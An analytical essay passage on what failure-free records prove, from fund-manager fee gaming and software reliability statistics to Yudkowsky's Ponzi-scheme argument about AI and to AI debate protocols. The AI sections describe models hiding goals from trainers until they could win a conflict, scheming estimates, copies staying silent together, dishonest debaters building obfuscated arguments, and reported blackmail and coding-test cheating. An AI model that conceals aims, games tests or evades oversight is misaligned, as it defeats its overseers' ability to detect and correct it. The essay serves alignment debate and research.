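If the bonus is delayed until the end of the ten years, a mimic whose fund crashes gets no bonus. If the fund survives, it has grown to $352 million and the bonus is $43.3 million. Foster and Young give $43.3 million as the expected bonus, but this seems to be a slip, because the formula leaves out the 61% chance of a crash. Including that chance lowers the expected bonus to about $17 million. This is still a lot of money for no skill, and the mimic also collects the 2% fee every year.

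Another proposal is to make the manager keep some of his own money in the fund. A crash would wipe out his stake, but the stake grows by the faked return in every year without a crash. On average the gains and losses cancel, so he expects to end up with as much as if he had bought the benchmark, plus his fees from other investors. He may also be able to protect his stake by making opposite trades elsewhere.

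Foster and Young find penalties the most satisfactory approach in theory. Suppose each manager must deposit $10 million, which he forfeits if the fund crashes. The mimic has a 38.6% chance of keeping the deposit and earning his fee, and otherwise loses the deposit, so the gamble is worth taking if the fee is above about $15.9 million. The skilled manager could have turned the same $10 million into $25.9 million, measured against the benchmark, so he also needs a fee above about $15.9 million. The two thresholds are equal for any deposit, so a contract that keeps out every mimic also keeps out every skilled manager.

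This result applies to mimics who care only about their average earnings. A more cautious mimic might not start a fund, although Foster and Young note that he could spread his risk by running several funds with independent bets. The result also accounts only for money and not for the threat of prison, which may deter a manager who knows he is a fraud but has no effect on one who believes in his own skill.

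The published version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), extends the result to clawbacks, which take back past bonuses after a loss. It concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers on their returns alone, and that reforms also need to make managers' positions and strategies visible. In the example above, an investor who could see that a $100 million fund had sold 110 million of these options could recognize the risk without waiting for a crash. Foster and Young concede that the undisguised strategy might not fool an auditor who found it, but a mimic can disguise it.

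### No failures in n trials

Suppose a tester runs a device or program n times, and each trial fails independently with the same unknown probability p. The chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) sets this equal to 0.05 and solves for p. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, p is close to 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, the "rule of three" gives an upper 95% confidence bound of 3/n on the failure rate. If the true rate were above 3/n, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in n trials. The probability that the rate is below 3/n also depends on what the tester believed beforehand, so it may not be 95%.

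*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three to surgeons when there are more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has performed an operation 100 times without a certain complication can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 3%. Lowering that bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 operations without the complication.

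The rule of three applies to independent trials, and devices that share a trigger provide fewer of them. For example, 1,000 devices might run for three years without a failure. If each device encounters the trigger independently, that is 3,000 device-years, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1% per device per year. If one condition would trigger the flaw in every device at once, there have been only three trials, one per year. The exact bound is then 63% a year, so the record rules out very little.

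### Software that must almost never fail

A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argue that this is less extreme than it sounds. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

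*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long testers would need to see a highly reliable system fail. Its example is a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which means an average of 10 billion hours between failures. A single copy on test would take about 1.14 million years to fail once. Ten thousand copies running together would take 114 years, and testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system. A single failure would still give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

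Butler and Finelli consider several ways round this, including running some systems faster in tests than in use. If a system receives one input a month and testers can check an input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time is 16 days. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs every second, so it has almost no idle time to skip.

Testers can also fix each fault as it appears and use the improvement so far to predict later reliability. Using published data for one program, Butler and Finelli estimated that testers would have to remove 23 faults before it was reliable enough, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Common faults show up early, and the rarer ones take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

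A third approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide each output. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

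Butler and Finelli also describe how a test without failures can mislead. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Anyone who took this as proof that the versions fail independently would calculate a failure rate for the whole system more than 300 times too low. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments on software can disprove a model of joint failures but can never confirm it for software this reliable.

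Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayes' rule. They consider an observer who begins with no opinion, in the sense of treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should give the following probability to a further t hours without one:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 and about a 0.1% chance of another million. An observer would need to see a billion hours without a failure to have a 50% chance of seeing a billion more.

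They admit that this starting point is rather unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about how a team built the software. So they ask what someone would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer must already have put that chance at 46% before any testing, so the test added hardly anything to the belief.

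A method's past successes are limited evidence that it will succeed on a new project. If a method has succeeded on all of n projects, and the observer knew nothing about it at the start, the probability that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the chance of failure on the next is one in twelve. This assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and engineers have no agreed measure of how similar two programs are.

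*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that it can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) concluded that the basic message of their earlier paper was still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the simulation may not match the real world, or the program that checks the answers may itself be wrong.

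They also corrected readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

### When the trigger cannot occur in the tests

All of these calculations assume that the trials resemble actual use. Littlewood and Strigini require test cases to be statistically representative of the inputs a program will receive in operation. They add that an operating system's reliability varies greatly from site to site, and that nobody knows how to predict it at one site from tests at another.

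Let q be the probability that a single trial includes the trigger. A flawed system then passes n trials with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 1%, a flawed system has only a 5% chance of passing 300 trials, so a clean result is good evidence that the flaw is absent. If q is zero, a flawed system passes every trial, just as a sound one would. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is then 1, and the clean record doesn't change the probability of a flaw. This was true of Google's region-by-region release in 2025, because the trigger was a policy change with blank fields and none occurred during the release.

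The tester rarely knows whether q is zero. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has a flaw. If it does, there is a 50% chance that the tests can reach the trigger, in which case each trial has a 1% chance of including it. After 300 trials without a failure, the probability of a flaw falls from 10% to 5.5%. After 1,000 it is 5.3%, and after a million it is still 5.3%. Almost all of the remaining probability is for a flaw whose trigger the tests can't reach, so more trials will barely reduce it. The tester would then do better to spend the money on a different kind of test, or on reading the design.

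The rule of three would give a very different impression. After a million clean trials the 95% bound on the failure rate is three in a million. That is correct for the conditions of the test, but the failure rate in use could be anything. (Attempts to forecast rare behaviour by AI models from a limited set of trials run into the same difficulty.)

Years of real use are usually better evidence than tests, because real use includes conditions that no tester thought of. It still covers only the conditions that have arisen so far. Littlewood and Strigini cite the US Bell system's telephone switches as an example of complex software with excellent reliability in service. The switches reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

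### When a clean record is good evidence

This reasoning may seem too strong. People trust old bridges because they have stood for a long time, and they are usually right to do so. If a record without failures were worthless whenever an untested trigger might exist, nobody could learn from experience.

A record without failures is evidence that a system is sound when people know enough about the mechanism to say what a flawed version would have done. Engineers know that a lighter lorry strains a bridge less than a heavier one, so if a 60-tonne lorry crosses safely, that is evidence that the bridge can carry any lighter one. Littlewood and Strigini call this property continuity. It lets designers build in a margin by making a structure withstand more than it will ever meet. But the crossing is little evidence of whether the bridge will sway dangerously in a high wind.

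Software mostly lacks continuity. A program that handles a million records may crash on one with a blank field, though that record is not a heavier load than the others by any measure. Littlewood and Strigini therefore regard stress testing of software as a way to find faults but a poor way to measure reliability.

People who know the mechanism can also tell which parts of a record to look at. In the worked example of the Ponzi scheme, meeting a mass withdrawal in year five would not have been evidence of honesty, because the promoter could still have paid it. But a fund that paid out 65% of balances in year eleven could not have been that scheme, so this one payment is better evidence than the ten years of ordinary payments before it.

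Varied conditions help for the same reason, as long as they include the trigger. A fund that has survived several stock market crashes has probably not been selling insurance against crashes all year round. But Foster and Young's mimic can choose what he insures against and on which day, and a crash in March does not hurt a fund whose options expired in January. When a manager can choose the trigger, seeing what he has sold is much more useful than adding more years or more kinds of market conditions to the record.

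A product's record also carries over to its next version if the change is small and its effects are well understood. Many kinds of machinery became reliable this way, through a long series of modest improvements, each proven in service. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to another part that cannot bear it. Evidence from some large programs suggests that after enough repairs, another repair is as likely to make the program worse as better.

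A clean record can justify the most confidence when there is already good reason to think that a system has no flaws. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini put more weight than they had before on the probability that a system is flawless, which they call the "probability of perfection". Suppose a short program comes with a mathematical proof, and an engineer is 90% sure that it has no faults. If it does have one, each realistic test has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing it. After 5,000 clean tests, the probability of a fault is below 0.1%, and a program without faults will not fail however long it runs. The tests could not have justified that much confidence without the proof. But the engineer's 90% is partly a guess, because nobody collects figures on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false, as Littlewood and Strigini complain.

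## The argument from Ponzi schemes to AI, premise by premise

A clean record is no evidence against a flaw if the trigger could not have occurred while people were watching. Some writers think this applies to the good behaviour of today's AI models, and they use Ponzi schemes to explain why. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this comparison in a March 2024 dialogue, *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*. He has argued for many years that AI much more capable than people would probably kill everyone.

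### The dialogue

A spokesperson for "Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated" tells an audience that everyone who invested with Bernie Bankman got back 144% of their money after two years, a gain of 20% a year. The spokesperson calls this an empirical fact and says that anyone who expects a different result is relying on theories about Bankman's motives and finances.

An epistemologist replies that nobody has observed what will happen to the next investors. "Past investors received 144%" and "future investors will receive 144%" are separate claims, and inferring the second from the first requires a theory. Bankman may invest well and pay people honestly, or he may pay earlier investors with later investors' money. Both theories predict the payments seen so far. His honesty is a latent variable, a hidden cause that people can only infer from its effects, so "he is honest" is as much a theory as "he is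 scheming".

The spokesperson asks why a greedy man would return money he could keep. The epistemologist answers that Bankman may return small sums and still steal a large one, because repaying a few investors attracts more of them and lets him keep his friends and his position in society.

A scientist in the audience accepts all this but still feels that "more of the same" is the more empirical prediction. The epistemologist asks whether that means Bankman will go on paying 20% a year forever. The scientist says no, because the observations come from the present social and economic context and would not apply after a nuclear war, for example. The epistemologist can likewise restrict the context to the period when Bankman is still collecting money. Neither restriction comes from the data. Physicists apply measurements of the electron's mass from before 2025 to later years because their theories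 give them no reason to think the date matters.

Yudkowsky accepts simple extrapolation for the electron, which has no known parts and has had the same mass at every measurement for a century. But Bankman has motives and a balance sheet, and people know a good deal about both. The epistemologist concludes that he is a fraud mainly because steady gains of 20% a year are very hard to earn, while repaying some investors to attract others is not unusual.

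The dialogue then turns to AI. A listener describes five stages that AI might go through, and admits that they are greatly oversimplified:

1. Models are too weak to think seriously about harming humanity, and their good behaviour probably hides very little.
2. Models sometimes talk about foolish harmful plans, without any deep drive behind them. Companies train the models to stop talking this way, after which nobody can tell what later models would have said.
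3. Models have more coherent goals, but training can still remove the goals that they reveal.
4. Models know what their trainers want to see and show it to them, so training no longer removes the goals they hide.
5. Models calculate that they would win a conflict with humanity, and start one.

In this story, a model at the fourth stage is like Bankman while he is still paying his investors. If someone asks each year whether a superintelligence has tried to destroy humanity, and the answer is always "no", they learn little about the fifth stage.

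### A change in conditions

The argument also works without a schemer. Machine-learning researchers use the term "distribution shift" when the data a model receives in use differ systematically from the data it learned from. They ordinarily check a model by testing it on some of the original data, held back from training. This test can reveal that a model has merely memorised its examples, but it can't show that the model will fail under new conditions, because the held-back data come from the old ones.

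Madoff's investors had better evidence than held-back data, because he had paid them through many years of rising and falling markets. But those years did not include a wave of withdrawals as large as the one in 2008. A system's survival through several changes in conditions is good evidence that it will survive similar changes, but may be no evidence that it will survive a different kind.

Some researchers are more optimistic about AI. They have found, across many models and kinds of change, that models which do better on familiar data usually do better on unfamiliar data too. This is a reason to expect some good behaviour to carry over, but the finding covers only the kinds of change they studied and mostly concerns how often a model gets the right answer. It does not measure whether a model would misuse power it has never had.

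An adversary may also cause the change. Investors who have read about Madoff know which warning signs to look for, but the next fraudster can read about him too and avoid showing those signs.

### The argument in four steps

Stripped of the story, the argument is:

1. Both a sound system and an unsound one would have behaved well so far.
2. The two would behave differently under some future condition.
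3. Nobody has tested the system under that condition.
4. Therefore its good behaviour so far does not settle whether it is sound.

The conclusion follows, but it leaves open how likely the system is to be unsound. An investor can conclude that Bankman is probably a fraud only by adding that frauds are common and honest returns of 20% a year are rare. Yudkowsky likewise needs further reasons for expecting dangerous goals to conclude that advanced AI will probably be dangerous.

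The first premise can also hold to different degrees, since the record is stronger evidence of soundness if an unsound system would probably have failed by now. Most of the serious disagreement about AI is over this premise.

For AI, the argument has two versions that are easy to confuse. In the first, the model people use today already has aims it conceals. In the second, today's model is harmless but a more capable successor won't be. The Ponzi scheme resembles the first version, because the same man takes the money and later fails to return it. Yudkowsky's listener suggests a different comparison for the second. Suppose someone had asked Bankman at age five whether he would ever steal, and he had said no because his parents would have hit him for any other answer. His answer would be poor evidence of how he would behave as an adult, even though he had no secret plan as a child.

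The second version is about how far one product's record applies to the next. Someone who thinks each new AI model is a modest revision of the last has more reason for confidence than someone who expects a sudden change in what models can do.

### Would an empiricist invest?

A commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue objected that a real empiricist would look beyond Bankman's payments, compare his returns with ordinary ones, ask how anybody could earn such returns, and look up how often such schemes turn out to be frauds. Another commenter argued more simply that most people who offered such lucrative deals in the past were swindlers, so Bankman probably is too. This argument also extrapolates from past observations, but its conclusion is the opposite of the spokesperson's.

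The reply is that somebody has to decide which past cases to count. Forecasters call the chosen group a reference class. The spokesperson uses Bankman's own past payments, while the commenter uses everyone who has made a similar offer. Choosing between them requires a view of what makes cases similar. A third commenter showed how a class can be too broad by joking that since many lucrative offers are frauds, investors should also avoid the S&P 500.

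For a fund this is a small difficulty. Common sense picks out a reasonable class, and there are hundreds of prosecuted schemes to put in it. The objection also leaves the four steps intact, since the empiricist is condemning Bankman on evidence from outside his record. For AI the choice is much harder, as people in this debate appeal to quite different classes:

| Reference class | What its history suggests about more capable AI |
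|---|---|
| AI models released so far | It will mostly be helpful |
| Cars, aircraft and electricity | It will become safer as people find and fix problems |
| Forecasts that human-level AI was close | It may be further off than people think |
| Prophecies of doom in general | The warnings are probably wrong |
| Warnings about disruption from new machines | The warnings may be partly right, as the Luddites' were |

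Yudkowsky would allow an argument from a reference class if there is only one defensible class and the new case is as similar to the old ones as they are to each other. Using previous years to predict when someone will finish this year's holiday shopping meets both conditions. Predicting what will happen with AI much more capable than people does not seem to meet either. This counts against anyone who treats one row of the table as decisive, including those who cite only warnings that came true.

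### What simple extrapolation gets right

Several commenters thought the scientist's point was stronger than it appears in the dialogue. People can't consider every possible explanation of what they see, and a long argument can go wrong at many steps. If an argument has five steps, each independently 80% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is only about 33%. A short extrapolation from data may therefore be more reliable than a long chain of reasoning about hidden causes.

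This is a good reason to doubt a detailed forecast such as the five stages. It is a weaker objection to the four steps, which need only the possibility of a hidden difference. And if the conclusion of the longer argument is a catastrophe, 33% is not very reassuring. (There may also be other routes to the same outcome, which the calculation leaves out.)

Another commenter proposed that when we know only how long a trend has lasted, we should expect it to last about as long again. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for software gives a similar answer. By the commenter's rule, an investor who knew only that Bankman had paid for two years would give him an even chance of paying for another two, which is far short of the spokesperson's certainty.

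Even this makes a growing scheme look better than it is. Suppose deposits double every year for ten years and the scheme then collapses. About half of all the money arrives in the last year, so the typical dollar goes in shortly before the collapse, when the scheme's track record is longest and most impressive.

### Does anyone hold the spokesperson's view?

Some readers complained that Yudkowsky had attacked a position nobody holds. One reviewer searched for people arguing that AI must be safe because it has not killed anyone yet, and found none. The nearest example was a 2015 remark by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared fearing killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. That comparison is consistent with the danger arriving one day. Another commenter found that the economist Alex Tabarrok had said he wanted to see that AI was dangerous before anyone stopped it. Tabarrok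 was asking for evidence of danger, not claiming that a lack of evidence proved AI safe.

Yudkowsky's defenders answered that people make the argument without spelling it out. They said that anyone who dismisses a danger as "hypothetical" and considers the matter closed is assuming that things nobody has seen are unlikely to happen. That seems fair, and the dialogue is useful against that habit. But it gives the bad argument to an "AI-permitting faction", as though that argument were the whole case for continuing to build AI.

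A long review under the dialogue described a better argument that sounds similar. If AI companies had found current models extremely hard to steer, everyone would rightly be more worried about future models. For example, training on human feedback might have barely worked, and models might have learned people's moral rules much more slowly than other tasks. Since that difficulty would have been bad news, the relative ease companies have had must be at least slightly good news.

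This reasoning is sound, so the first premise is too strong as it stands. Today's models would probably not behave exactly the same in worlds where advanced AI turns out well as in worlds where it turns out badly, though it is hard to say how much their behaviour would differ. In this debate, scheming means that an AI hides its real aims so that it can pursue them later. The reviewer put its probability at around 25% on simple arguments alone, and guessed that the evidence available before any catastrophe might change the odds by a factor of three in either direction. That would bring the probability to about 10% or 50%. Neither figure would settle the matter, but a regulator might well make different decisions depending on which it was.

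### Can anything refute the argument?

In the dialogue, the spokesperson asks whether the epistemologist is certain that the scheme will collapse within two years. The epistemologist isn't, because enough new investors might keep it going. The spokesperson then argues that the theory is unfalsifiable because, if Bankman pays again, the epistemologist will only say that he might fail later.

The epistemologist gives two answers. First, suppose one person says a coin always lands heads and another says it is fair. A single toss can refute only the first claim, by landing tails, but it would still be silly to assume that every coin found in the street always lands heads. Second, someone watching a man run towards a cliff may not know whether he will have fallen in five seconds. That uncertainty is no reason to prefer the theory that he can fly, even though that theory makes a definite prediction.

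These answers work against the spokesperson, but they also show that critics should make claims that can lose support over time, such as claims about probabilities. If a critic says the scheme has a 50% chance of collapsing in every two-year period, it has only a 3% chance of lasting ten years. If it does last that long, the critic should reconsider the estimate. If a critic says only that the scheme "might collapse later", its survival can't count against the claim.

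Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) raise a more serious form of the objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run Mechanize, an AI company whose work, critics say, will help destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. They criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The book's central claim is that AIs trained by current methods will end up with preferences very unlike human ones and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

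Barnett and colleagues ask that a theory about how training shapes an AI's motives make predictions about existing AIs. They say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares explain each new observation afterwards instead of predicting it. When a model behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their book that its developers trained it repeatedly until it did, so its good behaviour is poor evidence about what is inside it.

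Barnett and colleagues reply that one could be equally suspicious of anyone. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office may be generous or may be planning to poison everyone. Most conceivable motives for sharing cookies may not be generous. But without specific evidence of a plot, the poisoning theory is implausible.

The example does show that counting conceivable motives doesn't establish how likely each one is. But most people trust the cookies because they know that coworkers have shared food millions of times and hardly ever poisoned it. Nobody has comparable knowledge of AIs powerful enough to gain by turning on people. Without such a low base rate, the absence of specific evidence counts much less against the theory, though that doesn't make the theory likely.

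### Human motives and alien ones

The two sides do test one prediction against existing models. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of AI misbehaviour, including blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, and say one would expect these from "alien drives" that only mostly coincide with helpfulness. Barnett and colleagues answer that all the behaviour on the list is recognisably human, and so fits a theory of human-like drives better. They add that such behaviour is rare.

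A commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue discussed this exchange and suggested two replies. First, an alien that wanted to persuade or threaten people would do it in human language, so human-sounding misbehaviour is no evidence against alien motives. Second, some of what models do is quite strange, such as their reactions to inputs designed to confuse them. Barnett and colleagues had already discounted such inputs, because they see no reason to expect that a future superintelligence will work in an environment where inputs are selected to confuse it.

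If the first reply is right, and alien motives would produce human-sounding misbehaviour just as human motives would, then Yudkowsky and Soares can't use the list as evidence for alien motives. But showing that the drives are human offers only limited reassurance, since Madoff's motives were entirely human and he still ran a Ponzi scheme.

A Ponzi scheme is a good example of what Barnett and colleagues are asking for. Markopolos could not say when Madoff's fund would collapse, but anyone with access could test his suspicion before then, because the shares would be missing if Madoff was not really trading. A critic of AI should try to name a similar observation, one that is likely if models have hidden aims and unlikely if they don't. The reviewer who put scheming at 25% also thinks it is a bad sign when people call for drastic action without trying hard to name one.

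Failing to name such a test weakens a critic's case, but it is not evidence that the system is safe. The shares in the Ponzi scheme were missing before anybody looked for them.

### One try or many

Barnett and colleagues also dispute the third premise. Engineers made cars and aircraft safer by using them, seeing what went wrong and correcting it, and AI companies have done the same. Barnett and colleagues say language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, watched for problems and fixed them.

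Yudkowsky and Soares think this will stop working once an AI is powerful enough that it would succeed if it tried to kill everyone or resist correction. People can test their methods only before that point, but the methods have to work after it, on the first try. In their argument, the trigger is that power, and nobody can safely give it to an AI in a test.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that such a sharp line exists. Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily, yet it could not take over the world. They expect AIs to spend a long time in a similar middle range, where people would see problems and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with an analogy about enslaved dragons, whose slow growth hardly matters if they all turn on their owners once fully grown. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether slower growth would make them safer.

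The key question is whether an AI with dangerous aims would reveal them while it was still weak enough to stop. If it would gamble on a 10% chance of success, people should see failed attempts first. If it would wait until it was nearly certain to succeed, its odds could rise through the middle range without any visible attempt. Similarly, a Ponzi scheme can survive a fairly large run of withdrawals while it has enough cash, and its investors would take that as a good sign.

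Having many AIs makes a warning more likely only if they make their mistakes separately. Copies of one model share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, so they may judge a situation in the same way. In the extreme case, they would all stay quiet or all act together, and a thousand copies would give no more warning than one. Barnett and colleagues find it implausible that AIs in millions of conversations are all hiding the same plan. This is less implausible for copies than for millions of separate people, although the copies meet very different situations, which should produce at least some slips.

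### How far the likeness goes

A fraudster's record is especially untrustworthy because he intends to deceive and behaves best where people are looking. The four steps don't require an AI model to have intentions, since a capped smoke alarm has none and also looks sound. But varied tests tend to reveal a flaw that nobody is hiding, whereas a schemer can avoid being caught by them. The argument is therefore weaker for AI models than for Bankman if the models have no concealed aims.

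An intermediate case arises when a company trains a model to stop producing alarming statements, which may remove the cause of the statements or only the statements. The training can make the record look better than the model is, even if neither the model nor the company intends to deceive. Frauds can also start without a plan to deceive. Yudkowsky's epistemologist mentions that many promoters begin with an honest idea for making money and start paying old investors with new deposits only after the idea fails.

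The second difference is that a Ponzi scheme has growing debts, while an AI model may have no equivalent. A model might have a dangerous disposition that is never triggered and so never causes harm. Anyone who argues from Ponzi schemes that AI *must* end in disaster has overlooked this.

Yet the same difference makes an AI's clean record less informative. Ponzi schemes collapse eventually because their debts fall due, so a fund that has paid out for thirty years is unlikely to be an ordinary Ponzi scheme. If nothing forces an AI model's flaw to show, thirty years without a failure might be very little evidence that the flaw is absent.

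Base rates weaken the comparison further. Investors know that steady 20% returns are rare and that frauds offering them are common. Nobody knows how often attempts to train a highly capable AI with sound motives would fail. One commenter suspected that doubt about AI catastrophe is much more common among machine-learning experts than belief in Ponzi schemes is among economists. If so, a person can reject Yudkowsky's conclusion about AI without making the mistake that Bankman's victims made. Not knowing the base rate should make both sides less confident, and it doesn't support the claim that AI is safe.

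The Ponzi scheme's spokesperson wants to sell investments, and shows the audience the observations most likely to sell them. AI companies also sell the models they test, so they too may gain from the results they present. That doesn't make the results false, but the incentive is a reason to ask which tests the companies ran and which results they left out.

Finally, investigators could have checked Madoff's books against other people's records. An AI company can inspect every one of its model's weights, but researchers cannot yet reliably work out from them what aims the model has, if any. Access to the weights therefore reveals much less than access to a fund's accounts. This difference strengthens the argument, because it removes the simplest way to tell a sound system from an unsound one before the trigger.

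But a company can copy a model and put the copies through the same staged temptation thousands of times, which no examiner could have done with Madoff. Such experiments directly challenge the third premise. The reviewer who put the probability of scheming at 25% thinks the experiments could in principle settle the question either way, though perhaps only with a huge amount of work. They are most convincing if the model can't tell the staged temptation from a real one, because a model with concealed aims that could tell the difference would pass as easily as a sound one.

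## Knowing that a flaw exists and proving it to a judge

A critic can be sure that a system has a flaw and still have no evidence to show a judge. AI debate can help long before the system fails if the critic can say where the error is.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one AI system reviews another's change to a program, and their dispute narrows to which version of a library is in use. The judge can look that up without waiting for the program to crash.

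This can save the judge a lot of checking. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and the critic always knows which half of the remaining steps contains the error. Ten halvings leave the judge with a single step to check, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

### One false step in a thousand

Now suppose the critic knows that the conclusion is wrong but has no idea which step is false. If the judge can check ten steps chosen at random, the chance of finding the false one is 1%. If all ten are right, a judge who thought the argument was 50% likely to be sound should raise that to 50.3%. A 95% chance of finding the error would take 950 checks. Repeatedly halving the argument doesn't help either, because a critic who has to guess which half contains the false step each time will reach it about once in 1,000 attempts.

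An obfuscated argument contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knows that the conclusion is false. The problem was known in theory, but *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that dishonest debaters could often build such arguments in practice, when people debated physics questions in front of human judges.

A simple example uses RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody can factor it in practice. Fast tests can show that such a number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater who wants to deny this picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which, because anyone who could reliably do that could find a factor by repeating the question with new values of X.

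Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a careful judge. The honest debater could point out that checking a proof of the test is much easier than factoring the number. If nobody finds a mistake in the proof, that is some reason to trust it. The same isn't true of the dishonest argument, because nobody would expect to find its mistake.

The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. To build one, a debater looks for a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The claim should also sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then supports it with further claims of the same kind. After enough rounds, the debater either has a true answer or can rely on several false claims that nobody has identified.

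Judges can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones are often long too. Writing out less than half of one honest argument took around 30 statements. Of the final statements, the one the two sides disagreed about most was rated roughly 100% likely by one side and 96% by the other. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on such statements, which Barnes and Christiano call probably unreasonable.

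A dishonest critic can also attack a sound argument by saying it must contain an error somewhere. The judge then hears much the same exchange as before, in which the defender of a complicated argument says errors are unlikely and the critic says there is probably one but can't find it. The critic's failure to find an error is evidence for the argument only if the critic would probably have found one that was there. An expert may know this from long experience with similar problems and still be unable to convey it to a layperson.

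Opponents did better against some other dishonest tactics. For example, a debater may make a vague statement and later claim to have meant something else by it. Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by letting the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that has no information about how the debate continued. The opponent can then show the judge any contradiction as evidence. Barnes and Christiano had no such fix for obfuscated arguments.

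They conclude that people can trust a large argument only if random checks would expose its flaws. Random checks would do this if the argument is short enough to check, or so robust that its conclusion is wrong only if many steps are. In the example, if the conclusion could be wrong only when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps were false, ten random checks of an argument with a wrong conclusion would have at least a 65% chance of finding a false step, and thirty would have about a 96% chance. They believe that many important decisions don't rest on either kind of argument.

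### Letting the critic answer with probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first proposed in 2025, no longer requires the critic to find the error. One AI system, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each claim is to be true. A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is right.
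2. The prover breaks the claim into a few sub-claims, and the estimator assigns probabilities to them.
3. The prover picks one sub-claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
4. The prover breaks that sub-claim down in turn, and so on, until what remains is small enough for a human to judge.

In the last round, the prover receives s × (o − p), and the estimator loses the same amount. Here p is the estimator's probability, o is 1 if the human finds the claim true and 0 otherwise, and s is +1 if the prover said "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". Earlier rounds work similarly, but they compare the estimator's previous probability with what the new ones imply, and carry smaller rewards. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if the estimator's opening view agrees with the answer.

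Suppose the 1,000-step argument is split into ten parts, each with ten sections of ten steps. The estimator can determine that one step is false but not which one. It judges the conclusion wrong and gives each part a 90% chance of being sound. When the prover picks a part, the estimator gives each of its sections a 99% chance, and in the next round it gives each step in the chosen section a 99.9% chance.

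The prover chooses a step and says that the estimator's 99.9% probability is too low. If the prover can't locate the error either, the step is true 999 times in 1,000, and the prover gains 0.001 each time. Once in 1,000 times the step is false, and the prover loses 0.999. These average out to zero, so the dishonest prover gains nothing, even though the estimator never found the false step.

The same rules give some honest provers very little reward. Suppose all 1,000 steps are true and the estimator expresses the same doubts. The prover can now win every time, but only 0.001. The estimator has denied a true conclusion with almost no penalty by spreading its doubt thinly over many steps.

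Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable. Suppose somebody changes the answers to the sub-claims, each with probability at most ε. The breakdown is ρ-stable if the answer to the main claim then changes with probability at most ρ × ε. A claim that needs all ten of its parts to be true has a ρ of 10, because a 1% doubt about each part can add up to a 10% doubt about the whole.

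A claim supported by overlapping evidence can have a much lower ρ. In the paper's example, two thirds of the published studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. Overturning the majority would take flaws in a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If the flawed studies are a random quarter of the favourable ones, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being overturned, and the majority is certain to disappear. So ρ is 4, whether there are 60 studies or 6,000.

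Their main theorem has two parts. If the prover can answer every sub-claim correctly and the breakdown is stable, an honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, where d is the number of times the claim is broken down. This holds however powerful the estimator is. And for any prover there is an estimator, using not too much more computation, that limits the prover's average reward to about

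P(the prover's answer is right) × 1/ρ^(d+1)

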